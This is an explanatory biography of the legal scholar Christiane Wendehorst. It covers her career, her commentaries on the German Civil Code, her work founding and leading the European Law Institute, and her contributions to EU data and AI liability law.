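# Christiane Wendehorst: career, offices and main works

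## Legal training in Munich and Cambridge, and the first chairs, 1988–2008

Christiane Wendehorst (born 1968) is a jurist who trained in Germany and has been Professor of Civil Law at the University of Vienna since 2008. She is a founding member of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent membership body in Vienna that drafts proposals for improving European law. She was its President from 2017 to 2021 and is now its Scientific Director. Much of her recent work concerns data and artificial intelligence, but she first worked on older questions of private law, such as who must give back what when a contract fails or a payment goes to the wrong person.

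### How a German legal career works

Private law, which German and Austrian faculties also call civil law, governs relations between private parties. It covers contracts, compensation for damage, property, family and inheritance. In Germany, most of it is in the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, or BGB), in force since 1900. Law students finish their university course with the First State Examination. They then complete about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms before taking the Second State Examination, which qualifies them to become judges or lawyers. Examiners mark both on a scale of 0 to 18 points. Employers regard 9 points as a distinction, and the top grade begins at 14.

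A professorship traditionally requires two more qualifications, a doctorate and then the habilitation. For the habilitation, the candidate writes a second, usually much longer thesis. The faculty that accepts it grants a licence to teach named subjects, and the new *Privatdozent* may then lecture at a university but has no chair. A chair comes only with an offer (*Ruf*) from a university, which the candidate may decline. While a chair is vacant, the faculty often brings in a qualified outsider as acting holder (*Lehrstuhlvertreter*) to teach for a semester or two.

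German law professors also write commentaries. A commentary explains what each provision of a statute means, how the courts have applied it and which points remain in dispute. Judges and practising lawyers consult commentaries regularly, so a professor who writes one can influence court decisions.

### Munich and Cambridge, 1988–1998

Wendehorst studied law at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) Munich from 1988 to 1993, according to her German-language CV, *Lebenslauf* (Wendehorst, 2025). She held scholarships from the Maximilianeum foundation, the Free State of Bavaria and the German Academic Scholarship Foundation. She passed the First State Examination in 1993 with 14.04 points, just inside the top grade, and the Second in 1995 with 11.34. Between the two examinations, she trained in the district of the Munich Higher Regional Court and worked as a research assistant at LMU's Institute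 for International Law, where she stayed until 1998. In 1995 she spent time at the law firm Baker & McKenzie in Chicago.

Her CVs date her doctorate to 1995, while the author's note in her second book gives 1994. Both may be right, because German faculties usually issue the doctoral certificate only after the thesis is published, and her thesis dates from 1994 but was published in 1995.

She received a Bavarian state award for habilitation candidates to support her next thesis. She spent the academic year 1997/98 at Cambridge on a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), where she earned a Master of Laws (LL.M.) and won the university's C. J. Hamson Prize for Comparative Law. She completed her habilitation in Munich in 1998, and the faculty licensed her to teach civil law, commercial law, private international law, comparative law and legal methodology.

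### Which law governs a refugee?

*Der Flüchtling im deutschen internationalen Privatrecht* (Lass 1995) is Wendehorst's doctoral thesis on refugees in German private international law, published under her birth name. Private international law, also called conflict of laws, determines which country's private law a court applies when a case touches more than one country. In the 1990s German courts looked first to nationality on questions such as whether a person could marry or who would inherit. If two spouses shared a foreign nationality, a German judge might decide their divorce under that country's law.

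This rule ties refugees to the law of the state they have fled. The 1951 Geneva Refugee Convention therefore replaces nationality with domicile or, for people without a domicile, residence. To apply the Convention, a civil court must know whether a person is a refugee. Wendehorst returned to this difficulty in a 1999 article, listed among her early papers in *Publikationen* (Wendehorst, 2025). The article covers maintenance proceedings and whether administrative authorities' findings on refugee status bind the civil judge.

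The subject has since become more urgent. In a later Heidelberg thesis, *Der Flüchtling im Internationalen Familienrecht*, Heitmann starts from the migration debate that began in autumn 2015 and asks what conflict-of-laws rules can do about the tension between integration and cultural identity.

### *Anspruch und Ausgleich*: setting off gains and losses

The Munich law faculty accepted *Anspruch und Ausgleich* as Wendehorst's habilitation thesis in the summer semester of 1998, according to the book's preface (Wendehorst 1999). She also uses the preface to thank her academic teacher, Andreas Heldrich, and the second examiner, Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, whose writings on legal method and the law of obligations shaped the book.

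The book deals with the further gains and losses that often follow when an event gives one person a claim against another, and with how the law decides which of them change the amount due. Suppose, in an example not taken from the book, that B carelessly destroys A's fence. The fence had ten years of use left, and a new one costs €2,000 and lasts twenty years. If B pays the full €2,000, A ends up about €1,000 better off, so a German court would normally make a deduction. Now suppose that a neighbour who feels sorry for A also gives A €300. This too leaves A better off, but B may not normally deduct the gift.

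Lawyers often treat this as a calculation. Lecture notes from Saarland University describe the usual method, which is to compare a balance for what actually happened with one for what would have happened without the harmful event. Gains go on the actual side. This method gives no reason for including the better fence but leaving out the neighbour's €300.

Wendehorst noticed similar adjustments well beyond the law of damages. One group belongs to unjust enrichment, the law on returning what one received without a legal ground. In the standard case in the Saarland University notes, a debtor pays the same debt twice and the creditor must return the second payment. An honest recipient may sometimes deduct losses that the mistaken payment caused. Employment law has a comparable rule for workers whose employer fails to use their services. They keep their wages but must deduct what they earn elsewhere.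 According to Wendehorst, courts relied daily on a supposed doctrine of setting off gains, while most writers denied, with little explanation, that it rested on any general principles.

Wendehorst's own explanation begins with Aristotle, who described corrective justice as a mean between one party's gain and the other's loss. This description fits theft, where the thief has what the victim lacks, but it fits careless driving badly, because the driver gains nothing from the injury. She therefore gives up trying to explain liability itself in this way. She takes the claim as already laid down by the legal order, for whatever reasons, and applies Aristotle's idea to the gains and losses that arise once the claim takes effect.

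To do this, she builds what she calls the Allocatory Model. In it, a "distribution" is the state of the parties' assets at a given moment, including non-material goods and freedom of action. Some distributions are legally preferable to others, and when an event produces a legally undesirable one, a claim arises to correct it. The correction is rarely exact, and she calls what remains residual disturbances: advantages or disadvantages that one side still has afterwards. Her central thesis, the *Statikprinzip* or static principle, is that the law aims to remove as many of these as possible by setting them off against each other.

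In the fence case, A's residual advantage is the extra €1,000 in the fence's value, and B's residual disadvantage is having to pay for it. A single deduction removes both. The neighbour's gift is also an advantage to A, but other considerations prevent a deduction, above all the neighbour's wish to help A and not B. Wendehorst treats such refusals as conflicts between principles, including the protection of uninvolved third parties and private autonomy, which a judge must weigh in each case.

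Most of the book tests the principle on damages, unjust enrichment, disputes between owners and possessors, the unwinding of failed contracts, and claims for performance. Wendehorst then checks the result against proportionality, since she regards the static principle as private law's counterpart to the constitutional ban on excessive state action. Finally, she wants judges to fill gaps in the statute with a "general value adjustment" built on the principle, for instance when a bank has paid out money under a void loan.

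Mohr Siebeck, the publisher, writes in its summary of Wendehorst's book that earlier theories of corrective justice were "either tautological or empty". Her own theory has a weakness, because contrary cases will seldom refute it if every refusal to set off a gain can count as a collision with some other principle. She does accept one outright exception, in the rules on what possessors may recover for money they spent on someone else's property, so evidence can count against the theory. She doesn't claim that her model is the true structure of the law of obligations, and writes that it holds only as far as it is useful in explaining legal phenomena.

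### The Greifswald post of 1998/99

Biographies of Wendehorst describe her next post in three ways. Her English CV, *Curriculum Vitae* (Wendehorst 2024), lists it as "Professor of Law, University of Greifswald". Academia Europaea's member profile, *Christiane Wendehorst*, and European Forum Alpbach's speaker biography, *Christiane C. Wendehorst*, both name her as holder of the Gerd Bucerius Chair, an endowed professorship for private law, comparative law and legal harmonisation in the Baltic Sea region. In her German CV, however, Wendehorst calls herself *Lehrstuhlvertreterin*, the acting holder of a chair, and lists the offer of the Bucerius Chair separately.

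The University of Greifswald's announcements from the time support the German CV. Its last personnel notice of 1998, published by the German science press service idw as *Neujahrsgaben*, lists her under "offers" for the Bucerius Chair, separately from acceptances and appointments. The university's April 1999 notice, *Nach der tollen »Spiegel«-Ehrung auch noch dies*, does not include her among the appointments. In November 1999, the university announced in *Rechtsharmonisierung im Ostseeraum* that Helmut Heiss of Innsbruck had accepted the chair and taken it up on the first of that month. Wendehorst had by then moved to Göttingen.

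Most likely, Wendehorst taught at Greifswald as an acting chair holder, was offered the Bucerius Chair and did not take it up. The German CV names only the university, so it is unclear whether the chair she filled temporarily was the Bucerius Chair. "Professor" in the English CV is probably a loose translation of a German title that has no settled English equivalent.

### Göttingen: medical law and China, 1999–2008

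Wendehorst held her first chair at the University of Göttingen, covering civil law, medical law, private international law and comparative law. The post was graded C4, then the highest grade for a German professor. She directed the faculty's department for foreign and international private law until 2005, and then its institute for legal history, legal philosophy and comparative law. Throughout her Göttingen years she chaired panels for the First State Examination in Lower Saxony, and she was the faculty's dean of studies in 2007–2008.

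Medical law was a new subject for her, since her Munich licence had not covered it. The University of Göttingen's *Research & Education* describes the field as ranging from patient autonomy and reproductive medicine to transplantation and health insurance. She headed the department for medical and pharmaceutical law until 2005, according to the German CV. The English CV lists this post twice, with end dates of 2005 and 2008. The later date seems to include her time on the board of the Centre for Medical Law, which began in 2006.

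From 2001 to 2008 she sat on the ethics committee of the university hospital. Such committees review research on human beings before it begins, and their members include lawyers as well as doctors. Universitätsmedizin Göttingen's *Zusammensetzung Ethikkommission* (2024) lists law professors, clinicians and a medical ethicist on the present committee. Wendehorst lists related papers from this period on insurance for biomedical research, compensating patients without proof of fault, the confidentiality doctors owe to children, and the adoption of embryos.

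Her work on Chinese law began in 2000, when she became managing director of the Sino-German Institute for Legal Studies, a post she held until she left for Vienna. The institute is a joint project of the universities of Göttingen and Nanjing and goes back to 1988, according to DAAD's *Deutsch-Chinesisches Institut für Rechtswissenschaft der Universität Nanjing*. It trains Chinese and German students and takes part in the two countries' official dialogue on the rule of law. It began with civil and commercial law and added public law in 2001, according to the University of Göttingen's *History of the Institute*.

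From 2005 to 2009, Wendehorst belonged to the Sino-German Dialogue Forum, an advisory body that reported directly to both governments. She was President of the European China Law Studies Association from 2006 to 2009 and Vice-President until 2013; Academia Europaea calls her the association's founding president. She wrote on China's new property law in 2008. In the title of a 2009 essay, she asked whether the rule-of-law dialogue was progress or a fig leaf.

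### The commentaries on the German Civil Code

Three commentaries that Wendehorst began in these years have continued long after her move to Vienna. She dates the first to 2001, when she covered the new Distance Selling Act for the *Münchener Kommentar*, a multi-volume commentary on the Civil Code. The act gave consumers who buy by telephone, post or internet a right to withdraw from the contract. Parliament soon moved its rules into the Civil Code, and EU directives repeatedly changed them. She lists the versions of 2003, 2006, 2007, 2012 and 2016 as complete revisions. The text grew from 128 pages in 2001 to about 200 by 2022, when it covered a wider group of provisions.

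The second commentary, on unjust enrichment (sections 812 to 822 of the Code), appeared in 2003 and reached its fifth printed edition in 2023. She also updates an online version continuously. The third covers the German conflict rules for property, which determine, for example, which country's law decides who owns a stolen car that a buyer has taken across a border. It dates from 2004 and reached its seventh version in 2025.

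The subjects follow from her two theses. Her doctorate was in conflict of laws, and unjust enrichment has its own chapter in *Anspruch und Ausgleich*. Distance selling is also linked to that book, which examines the older statutory rights to withdraw from doorstep sales and consumer loans. The same problem of residual gains and losses arises when a customer sends back a used coffee machine, because the seller returns the price and someone must bear the machine's loss in value.

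Writing commentaries required a different method from her thesis, in which she could collect scattered rules and look for one principle behind them. A commentator has to follow the order of the statute and answer the questions that courts face, including those on which the legislature has been inconsistent. In 2011, when the German legislature again amended the rules on compensation for used goods after withdrawal from a contract, Wendehorst titled her article on the change "Dauerbaustelle Verbrauchervertrag" ("The consumer contract as a permanent building site"). She has continued to write commentaries, most recently on the EU's AI Act.

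## The Vienna chair and the European Law Institute, from 2008

Wendehorst left Göttingen in 2008 to become Professor of Civil Law at the University of Vienna. Austria has its own civil code, in force since 1812, so she now taught Austrian law while still writing commentaries on German law. The two systems overlap in consumer law, because much of it comes from EU directives, which member states must put into national law.

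In 2011 she and the Austrian jurist Brigitta Zöchling-Jud published a short introduction to private law for students, which reached its fourteenth edition in 2024. Since 2017 she has also helped lead the university's Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law. Her CVs give her title there as deputy director, while her University of Vienna staff profile, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Christiane Wendehorst, LL.M. (Cantab.)*, gives it as "Co-Head".

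### From consumer credit to European contract law

Wendehorst's first large work on Austrian law was *Verbraucherkreditrecht* (2010), a 552-page book on consumer credit law that she also wrote with Zöchling-Jud. Austria put the EU's 2008 directive on consumer credit into effect the same year. The directive standardised what lenders must tell borrowers and gave borrowers fourteen days to withdraw from a loan. Member states could not keep stricter rules of their own on the points it covered, an approach EU lawyers call full harmonisation. Wendehorst dealt with full harmonisation again in later projects.

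She had already dealt with part of the subject, withdrawal from consumer loans, in *Anspruch und Ausgleich*, but now she worked at the European level. In 2009 she and Zöchling-Jud edited a volume on whether Europe was about to reorganise consumer law, and in 2011 they sent the European Commission an Austrian academic position paper on its plans for a European contract law.

### The founding of the ELI, 2008–2011

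The American Law Institute (ALI), founded in 1923, brings together US judges, practising lawyers and professors to write orderly statements of the law. American courts often cite these statements, although they don't have to. European lawyers had discussed a counterpart for more than a decade before two groups began to organise one, according to the European Law Institute's anniversary brochure, *ELI Members’ Day* (2023).

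The first group met in Brussels in October 2008 and in March 2010 formed the Association for a European Law Institute (ELIA), with Wendehorst on its board. The second came from the European University Institute in Florence, which held its own conference in April 2010. Their plans overlapped so much that colleagues feared they would compete. In June 2010 Reinhard Zimmermann invited both groups to the Max Planck Institute for private law in Hamburg, where he was a director, and they agreed to look for a common approach.

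A joint project group met in Vienna that November and set up three working groups. Wendehorst coordinated the first with the Italian jurists Fabrizio Cafaggi and Sabino Cassese. This group had to draft a manifesto and a statute and propose a country of incorporation. Wendehorst later called the drafting task "one of the greatest privileges of my life". On 15 and 16 April 2011 the founding committee met in Athens, adopted both texts, appointed the first Council and accepted her group's proposal to found the institute as a non-profit association under Belgian law. The founding congress followed in Paris on 1 June. The University of Vienna has hosted the secretariat since 2011.

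The ELI began with 52 individual and four institutional founding members. By June 2023 it had 1,617 individual and 139 institutional members.

### How the institute works, and her offices in it

Under the European Law Institute's *ELI Statute*, the individual members, called Fellows, form a General Assembly, which elects the Council. A Senate of distinguished outsiders gives advice. The Executive Committee handles administration. It consists of the President, two Vice-Presidents, the Treasurer and three further members, according to the European Law Institute's *Executive Committee* page. The President therefore leads the institute as part of a committee and cannot single-handedly issue texts in its name. A draft becomes an official ELI statement when the Council endorses it, as it did with the statement on sales law in the European Law Institute's *Council decision CD 2012/5* (2012).

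Even then, the text is not binding, because the ELI is a private association without legislative power. Its proposals take effect only if a legislature enacts them, a court adopts their reasoning, or the parties to a contract choose to use them.

Wendehorst sat on the Executive Committee for its first ten years, as Treasurer from 2011 to 2013, Vice-President from 2013 to 2017 and President from 2017 to 2021. She was the third President, after Sir Francis Jacobs and Diana Wallis, and served two terms. She continued drafting as President. In 2019 she and two colleagues produced guidance to help couples in Europe settle property and inheritance questions by agreement, and in 2020 she co-wrote the ELI's eight-page principles for the COVID-19 crisis.

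In September 2021 she became the first Scientific Director of the European Law Institute (ELI). The institute's *Scientific Director* page describes the job as guiding project teams, finding topics for new projects, spreading the results and discussing how to implement them. Her CVs also date the appointment to 2021, but the University of Vienna profile gives 2022. The later year must be a mistake or refer to something other than the appointment, because the American Law Institute's *Christiane Wendehorst Appointed Scientific Director of ELI* is dated 1 November 2021. She has continued drafting since her appointment, working on an ELI draft on product liability and a paper on the definition of an AI system.

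### The Common European Sales Law

The first EU proposal she worked on for the ELI was the Common European Sales Law, which the Commission put forward in October 2011. An Austrian shop that directs its sales at consumers in France cannot avoid the mandatory parts of French consumer law by writing Austrian law into its terms, so a trader who sells to the whole EU may face more than two dozen sets of rules. The proposed law was to be an additional set of contract rules that the parties to a cross-border sale could choose in place of a national one.

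The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the proposal, arguing in *Common European Sales Law* (2013) that an optional regime was unsuitable for consumer contracts and that existing directives were a solid enough basis. The ELI took a more favourable view. Its working party, chaired by the English judge Sir John Thomas (later Lord Thomas), left aside the political dispute and whether the EU had the power to pass such a law. Wendehorst was one of three drafters of the 331-page statement, which reviewed the proposal and recommended changes. By the ELI's own account, in *ELI Proposal for a Regulation on a Common European Sales Law*, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee took up many of them in its draft report of February 2013.

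A supplement in 2014 questioned the proposal's distinction between consumers, small firms and large firms, because an online seller often cannot tell which kind of customer it has. The supplement recommended that the rules depend instead on how the parties made the contract. A plumber who clicks through a web shop's standard terms would have the same protection as a private customer, because he has no more chance to negotiate. A company that negotiates by individual emails would fall outside the special rules.

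The Parliament supported an amended sales law in February 2014, but the member states did not agree on it, and in December the Commission announced that it would replace the proposal. The ELI responded with a second supplement, *Unlocking the Digital Single Market* (2015). It recommended a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, covering goods, digital content and most services sold online. It also recommended that the rules protect every customer who contracts on standard terms and be complete enough that nobody needs to consult national law.

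In December 2015 the European Commission proposed two consumer directives, one on digital content and one on online sales of goods. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2015)634* (2015) presents them as drawing on the sales law negotiations but no longer following the same approach.

### The statement on digital content

Wendehorst was again one of the reporters who led the drafting of the ELI's response to the digital content proposal. The European Law Institute (2016) welcomed the basic idea, since most member states had no special rules for people who buy a faulty app or film download. But it doubted that fully harmonising a few consumer topics was the best method, and warned that the directives would reduce protection in some countries. Three years later, the legislature adopted Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content, together with a directive on the sale of goods.

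| Question | Commission proposal, 2015 | ELI request, 2016 | Law adopted in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the directive cover software built into goods? | No, if it is subordinate to the goods' main functions | Yes | No, but the directive on goods covers it and requires updates |
| Do users who "pay" with data have rights? | Only if they actively provide the data | Yes, whenever the trader collects data for its own purposes | Yes, if they provide personal data; the recitals generally exclude mere collection of metadata |
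| Can a trader supply less than normal quality? | Yes, by clear contract terms | Only if the consumer expressly accepts it | Only if the consumer expressly and separately accepts it |
| How long must updates continue? | As the contract provides | If the contract sets no period, as long as the consumer may reasonably expect | For a single supply, as long as the consumer may reasonably expect |
| Is there a minimum period for claims? | No | Yes | At least two years for a single supply |
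| Is privacy by design part of the required quality? | No express rule | Yes, in the articles | Only in the recitals |

The rule on lower quality matters most in practice. Few people read terms and conditions, so under the 2015 text a trader could have sold software with serious gaps and pointed to a clause that disclosed them. The final rule is close to what the ELI wanted, but this is weak evidence that the Parliament and the member states were following the ELI, since they negotiated for more than three years with advice from many sides. The Parliament and the member states kept the Commission's method on full harmonisation.

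### The *Principles for a Data Economy*

The next project began in 2016, without a Commission proposal, when the ALI and the ELI started to discuss joint rules for trade in data. In 2018 they appointed Wendehorst and Neil Cohen of Brooklyn Law School as Reporters. After a series of drafts, the ALI's members approved the text in May 2021 and the ELI's Council in September. The final version, the American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), contains 40 principles with comments and worked examples.

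The project team's short *Guide to the ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (Weise, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) explains why existing law fits data badly. The law of sale is designed for goods such as a tractor, which can plough only one field at a time, whereas many people can copy and use the same data at once, at almost no cost. Intellectual property law concerns permission to use a protected creation, but data buyers usually want large quantities of machine-readable records, which may not be anyone's creation in that sense.

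#### Contracts and later buyers

Suppose a company pays for soil data under a contract that does not cover how it may use them. Under the Principles, its rights depend on how it receives the data. If the supplier transfers the data into the company's control, the company is treated like a buyer and may use them for any lawful purpose that respects the rights of others. If it can only access the data on the supplier's server, it is closer to a licensee and must keep to the agreed purposes. Both rules apply unless the parties agree otherwise.

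The text has such rules for nine types of contract. Five concern supplying or sharing data, including arrangements in which several firms pool their data. The other four concern services, such as processing data for a customer or running a marketplace. A firm that processes data for someone else may not normally use that data for its own purposes.

A contract binds only its parties, so a limit on the use of data does not automatically bind someone who later buys them. In one of the guide's examples, a tractor manufacturer sells data to a fertiliser producer, which may resell them but may use them only to improve fertilisers. The producer resells them without mentioning this limit, and the second buyer uses them to write software. Under the Principles, the producer has acted wrongfully because it had to pass on the restriction. The second buyer has acted wrongfully only if it knew of the breach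 or would have discovered it by reasonable enquiry.

The Principles also cover results derived from wrongfully used data. In another example, a developer has permission to use traffic data for a parking app but uses them to calculate car emissions. The developer must normally delete the results, but if that would destroy a large investment for little reason, it may keep them and pay compensation.

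#### Who has rights in a tractor's data?

The best-known part of the text concerns "co-generated data", which more than one party has helped to produce. It recognises four possible rights against whoever controls the data: to get access, to have a use stopped, to have errors corrected and, in exceptional cases, to receive a share of the profits.

A farm company might buy a "smart" tractor that it can start only after accepting agreements with the manufacturer and other firms, whose services record the condition of the machine and the soil. After an accident, the manufacturer's authorised workshop declares the tractor beyond repair. The farm wants a second opinion, but an independent workshop cannot give one without data that the manufacturer holds.

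A court applying the Principles would first look at the farm's share in generating the data. The strongest contribution is being the subject of the data, or owning or operating the thing they describe. The second strongest is producing the data through one's own activity or equipment. The farm has contributed in both ways. The manufacturer has also contributed, by developing the tractor and its software, but this type of contribution ranks lower.

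A share alone does not create a right, so the court must also weigh the farm's reason for wanting the data, the opposing interests of the manufacturer and third parties, any inequality in bargaining power, and the public interest. Repair is a recognised reason if the manufacturer could have foreseen the need. The farm has little bargaining power because it has already paid for the tractor. Under the Principles, it should get the data or be able to send the workshop to fetch them. The court would then settle the format, timing and price, and could require safeguards for trade secrets or personal data.

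The same farm might need the data to resell the tractor, to prove the quality of land it has sold, or to switch to another make. It would find it harder to stop a particular use of the data. If the manufacturer put the farm's soil data into a database for people buying farmland, the farm would have to show that this would probably cause it significant harm. It would also have to show that it had contributed the data for a purpose incompatible with this use, and that it could not have been expected to contribute it if it had foreseen the harm.

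#### An objection: more rights, less access

Critics of data ownership fear that new rights will restrict access to data. *The argument against property* (2021), from Open Future, a European think tank that promotes open access, made this case during the EU's review of its special right for database makers. On this view, a new property right would be one more obstacle to sharing data.

The reply is that the objection concerns exclusive rights, which let an owner keep everyone else out. The farm's right of access gives one more party the data, and the manufacturer keeps its own copy. Weise and colleagues leave open whether such rights should be called "property", but stress that they do not bind everyone, as intellectual property rights do. This answers the objection for the right of access. It is less convincing for the right to stop a use, which does prevent others from using data, though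 the demanding conditions should keep such cases rare.

A related worry is that nobody could use a large dataset if everyone who had contributed a small part of it had a claim. The Principles therefore disregard insignificant contributions. They set no numerical threshold for significance, and because several factors count, a firm may not know before a lawsuit whether it must share the data.

Property lawyers have older rules for comparable situations, such as when one person's grain is mixed with another's. Van Erp and Swinnen (2022), in *The legal status of co-generated data*, study the Principles alongside these rules. The Reporters also make the comparison in their notes, but physical mixing forces the law to decide who owns a single pile, whereas data can be copied.

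### Comparison with the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has applied since September 2025. It gives users of connected products a right to the data their use generates and lets them have the data sent to someone else. The farm with the damaged tractor would therefore probably succeed under either text.

A user seeking data would have less to prove under the Data Act than under the Principles. In her talk on the Commission's 2022 proposal, *The ALI-ELI Principles and the proposed Data Act*, Wendehorst (2022) pointed out that users needed no specific reason, such as repair, because the wish to make more data available was reason enough. She placed the Principles slightly further towards protection. The final Act kept the proposal's approach, which makes results easier to predict, but it reserves the right to users. A company that makes a tractor's motor and needs performance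 data to check the motor's quality could have its own claim under the Principles. Under the Data Act, it generally depends on the farmer to request the transfer.

It is uncertain how much the Principles influenced the Act. Weise and colleagues say that the team's work with the Commission led to its approach being "reflected" in the Act, and Wendehorst said in her talk that the proposal had taken up many core concepts, but both accounts come from participants. The ELI did answer the Commission's consultations in 2020 and 2021, and according to the Reporters' notes, the term "co-generated data" in the Commission's 2020 data strategy came from their project. But EU law already included rights to move personal data and bank account data, and the Commission could have built on those. According to the guide, the German Data Ethics Commission and a working group of the Global Partnership on AI also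 adopted or used the team's ideas. Wendehorst co-chaired the German body and co-wrote the working group's paper, so neither is an independent endorsement.

Wendehorst had reservations about Article 4(6) of the proposal, which allowed a manufacturer to use non-personal data from a product only under a contract with the user. She asked whether this protected non-personal data more strictly than personal data, and whether users had to be free to refuse the contract. The second question matters to a farmer whose tractor will not start until he accepts the terms. The final Act keeps the contract requirement in Article 4(13), along with the proposal's ban on using the data to learn about the user's finances, assets or production methods in a way that could harm the user's commercial position.

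## Advice to governments and the debate on liability for AI, 2014–2026

The ELI can only offer its texts to legislatures. Wendehorst has also advised governments and EU institutions directly, both on official commissions and through commissioned studies. Wendehorst's German CV gives these posts and dates:

| Years | Body | Appointed by or attached to |
|---|---|---|
| since 2013 | Advisory council on European law | Austrian Foreign Ministry |
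| since 2014 | Bioethics Commission | Austrian Federal Chancellery |
| 2018–2019 | Data Ethics Commission | German federal government |
| 2018–2020 | Expert group on liability and new technologies | European Commission |
| since 2020 | Global Partnership on AI | Nominated by the EU |
| 2020–2022 | Expert board on the law of the Covid-19 pandemic | Austrian Health Ministry |
| 2022 | Expert round on compulsory vaccination | Austrian Federal Chancellery |
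| 2022–2025 | Expert group on data-sharing and cloud contracts | European Commission |

Several of her Austrian posts involve medical law, which she had taught in Göttingen. In 2014 she wrote a comment on Austria's bill on reproductive medicine, and during the pandemic she co-edited a volume on coronavirus and the law in Europe. Her work on AI liability grew out of the two bodies she joined in 2018.

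### The German Data Ethics Commission, 2018–2019

The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission on 18 July 2018 and gave it a year to propose ethical guidelines and rules for data and AI. Wendehorst co-chaired it with the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen. Its members came from research, politics, industry, privacy and consumer protection, according to *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI). On 23 October 2019 the commission presented a 240-page opinion with 75 recommendations.

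The government had asked about AI, but the commission chose the wider term "algorithmic systems" because it saw AI as only one kind of algorithmic system. Wendehorst later explained in her talk *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wendehorst 2021) that the ethical and legal consequences may depend more on how such a system is used than on how its algorithm was created. For example, a bad credit formula harms a customer whether a programmer wrote it or a computer derived it from data.

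The Data Ethics Commission (2019) also distinguished three degrees of automation. If a bank clerk reads a computed score and decides freely about a loan, the decision is "algorithm-based". If the clerk still signs but the score leaves little real choice, it is "algorithm-driven". If the system refuses the loan by itself, it is "algorithm-determined".

The commission's main proposal was to regulate each system according to its "criticality", meaning how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. Likelihood depends, among other things, on how large a part the algorithm plays in the decision and whether anyone can reverse the effects. The opinion has five levels:

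| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as transparency duties, a published risk assessment and later checks |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Additional measures such as approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Additional measures such as a live interface for constant official oversight |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

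The commission wanted the EU to put this scheme into a regulation for all sectors, with more detailed rules for particular ones. Operators would have to label their systems from Level 2 upwards, and at any level where people might mistake a machine for a human being in an ethically problematic way.

In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the industry association Bitkom predicted that the scheme would lead to over-regulation and useless bureaucracy, and complained that the commission saw a potential for harm even in the algorithm of a drinks machine. The drinks machine is a weak example, because a system with negligible potential for harm belongs in Level 1 and needs no special measures. The complaint is stronger at Level 2, where "some" potential for harm would be enough to require a published risk assessment. The commission left the legislature to work out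 the criteria for sorting systems into levels.

The commission rejected ownership rights in data and recommended the same four rights as the *Principles for a Data Economy*. It advised against describing personal data as "counter-performance" for a service, and wanted consumers to have reasonable alternatives, such as paying with money. According to Wendehorst's talk, the commission thought that the existing liability rules needed a "digital fitness check" and might have to change. It opposed recognising machines as "electronic persons" and wanted operators to be liable for their systems much as employers are liable for their staff.

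### The 2019 report on liability for AI

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving the most advanced robots their own legal status, so that they could owe compensation themselves. The proposal met strong criticism. In 2018 the European Commission set up an expert group on liability with two parts. One dealt with the existing Product Liability Directive and consisted largely of interested parties. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had a wider mandate and consisted mainly of academics. Only the second published an official report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, in November 2019. Wendehorst wrote it with Bernhard Koch, Piotr Machnikowski and other members.

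The report starts from the difficulty of proving what went wrong. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Wendehorst 2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, Wendehorst gives the example of a smart watering system that floods a property. The cause may be the system itself, a humidity sensor the owner bought separately, or weather data from another company. Updates may have changed the system since it was sold. If it uses machine learning, even an expert may be unable to explain its behaviour.

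#### Who should pay

The group recommended strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for technologies used in public spaces that can typically cause significant harm. It said the operator should bear this liability because the operator controls the risk and benefits from the use.

A driverless bus, for example, may have two operators, a company that decides when and where it travels and another firm that continuously supplies its navigation data and updates. The group called the bus company the "frontend operator" and the supplier the "backend operator", and placed liability on whichever has more control over the risk. Wendehorst writes in the Cambridge chapter that she devised this distinction. The European Parliament adopted it in a draft regulation on AI liability in October 2020.

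The producer would remain liable for defects, including those in software. It would also be liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as it still controls the updates.

The group also wanted to make claims easier to prove. If an injured person could show a defect only with disproportionate difficulty or expense, the producer would have to prove that the product was not defective. If a device should have recorded its operation but did not, a court could presume that the missing data would have supported the claim.

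If a machine does an employee's work, its operator should be liable for it to the same extent as an employer is for an employee. A hospital, for example, would be liable for a surgical robot as it is for a surgeon. Lawyers call liability for someone else's conduct vicarious liability.

The group considered legal personality for machines unnecessary, because the law can attribute the harm they cause to existing people and companies. Legal personality would not simplify compensation either, since a robot can pay only if somebody first gives it money or insurance.

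Much of this agrees with the Data Ethics Commission's position, but Wendehorst belonged to both bodies, so the agreement is not independent support.

### Physical harm and harm to fundamental rights

Wendehorst's own writings add a distinction between two kinds of risk. She called them "physical" and "social" risks in her 2020 article "Strict Liability for AI and other Emerging Technologies", and "safety risks" and "fundamental rights risks" in the Cambridge chapter. Safety risks include death, injury and damage to property, and she adds damage to data and other digital systems. Fundamental rights risks include discrimination, manipulation and exploitation. She considers this second kind more specific to AI, although most of the debate on liability has concerned accidents.

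The boundary between traditional safety risks and fundamental rights risks is not always clear. Diagnosed depression caused by software is a safety risk, while stress or anxiety without a diagnosis is closer to a fundamental rights risk. Purely financial losses are also hard to classify, for example when an AI system manipulates consumers into buying overpriced goods.

#### A cleaning robot knocks someone over

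*AI liability in Europe* (Wendehorst 2022), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a cleaning robot that injures a passer-by in a public place. If a human cleaner had caused the injury, the victim could normally show negligence, and the cleaner and possibly the employer would have to pay.

The robot cannot be liable, and many courts refuse to extend the rules on employees to machines. To receive any compensation, the victim must therefore usually prove either that a defect in the robot caused the accident or that the operator caused it by breaking a duty of care, for instance by using the robot for the wrong task or missing an update.

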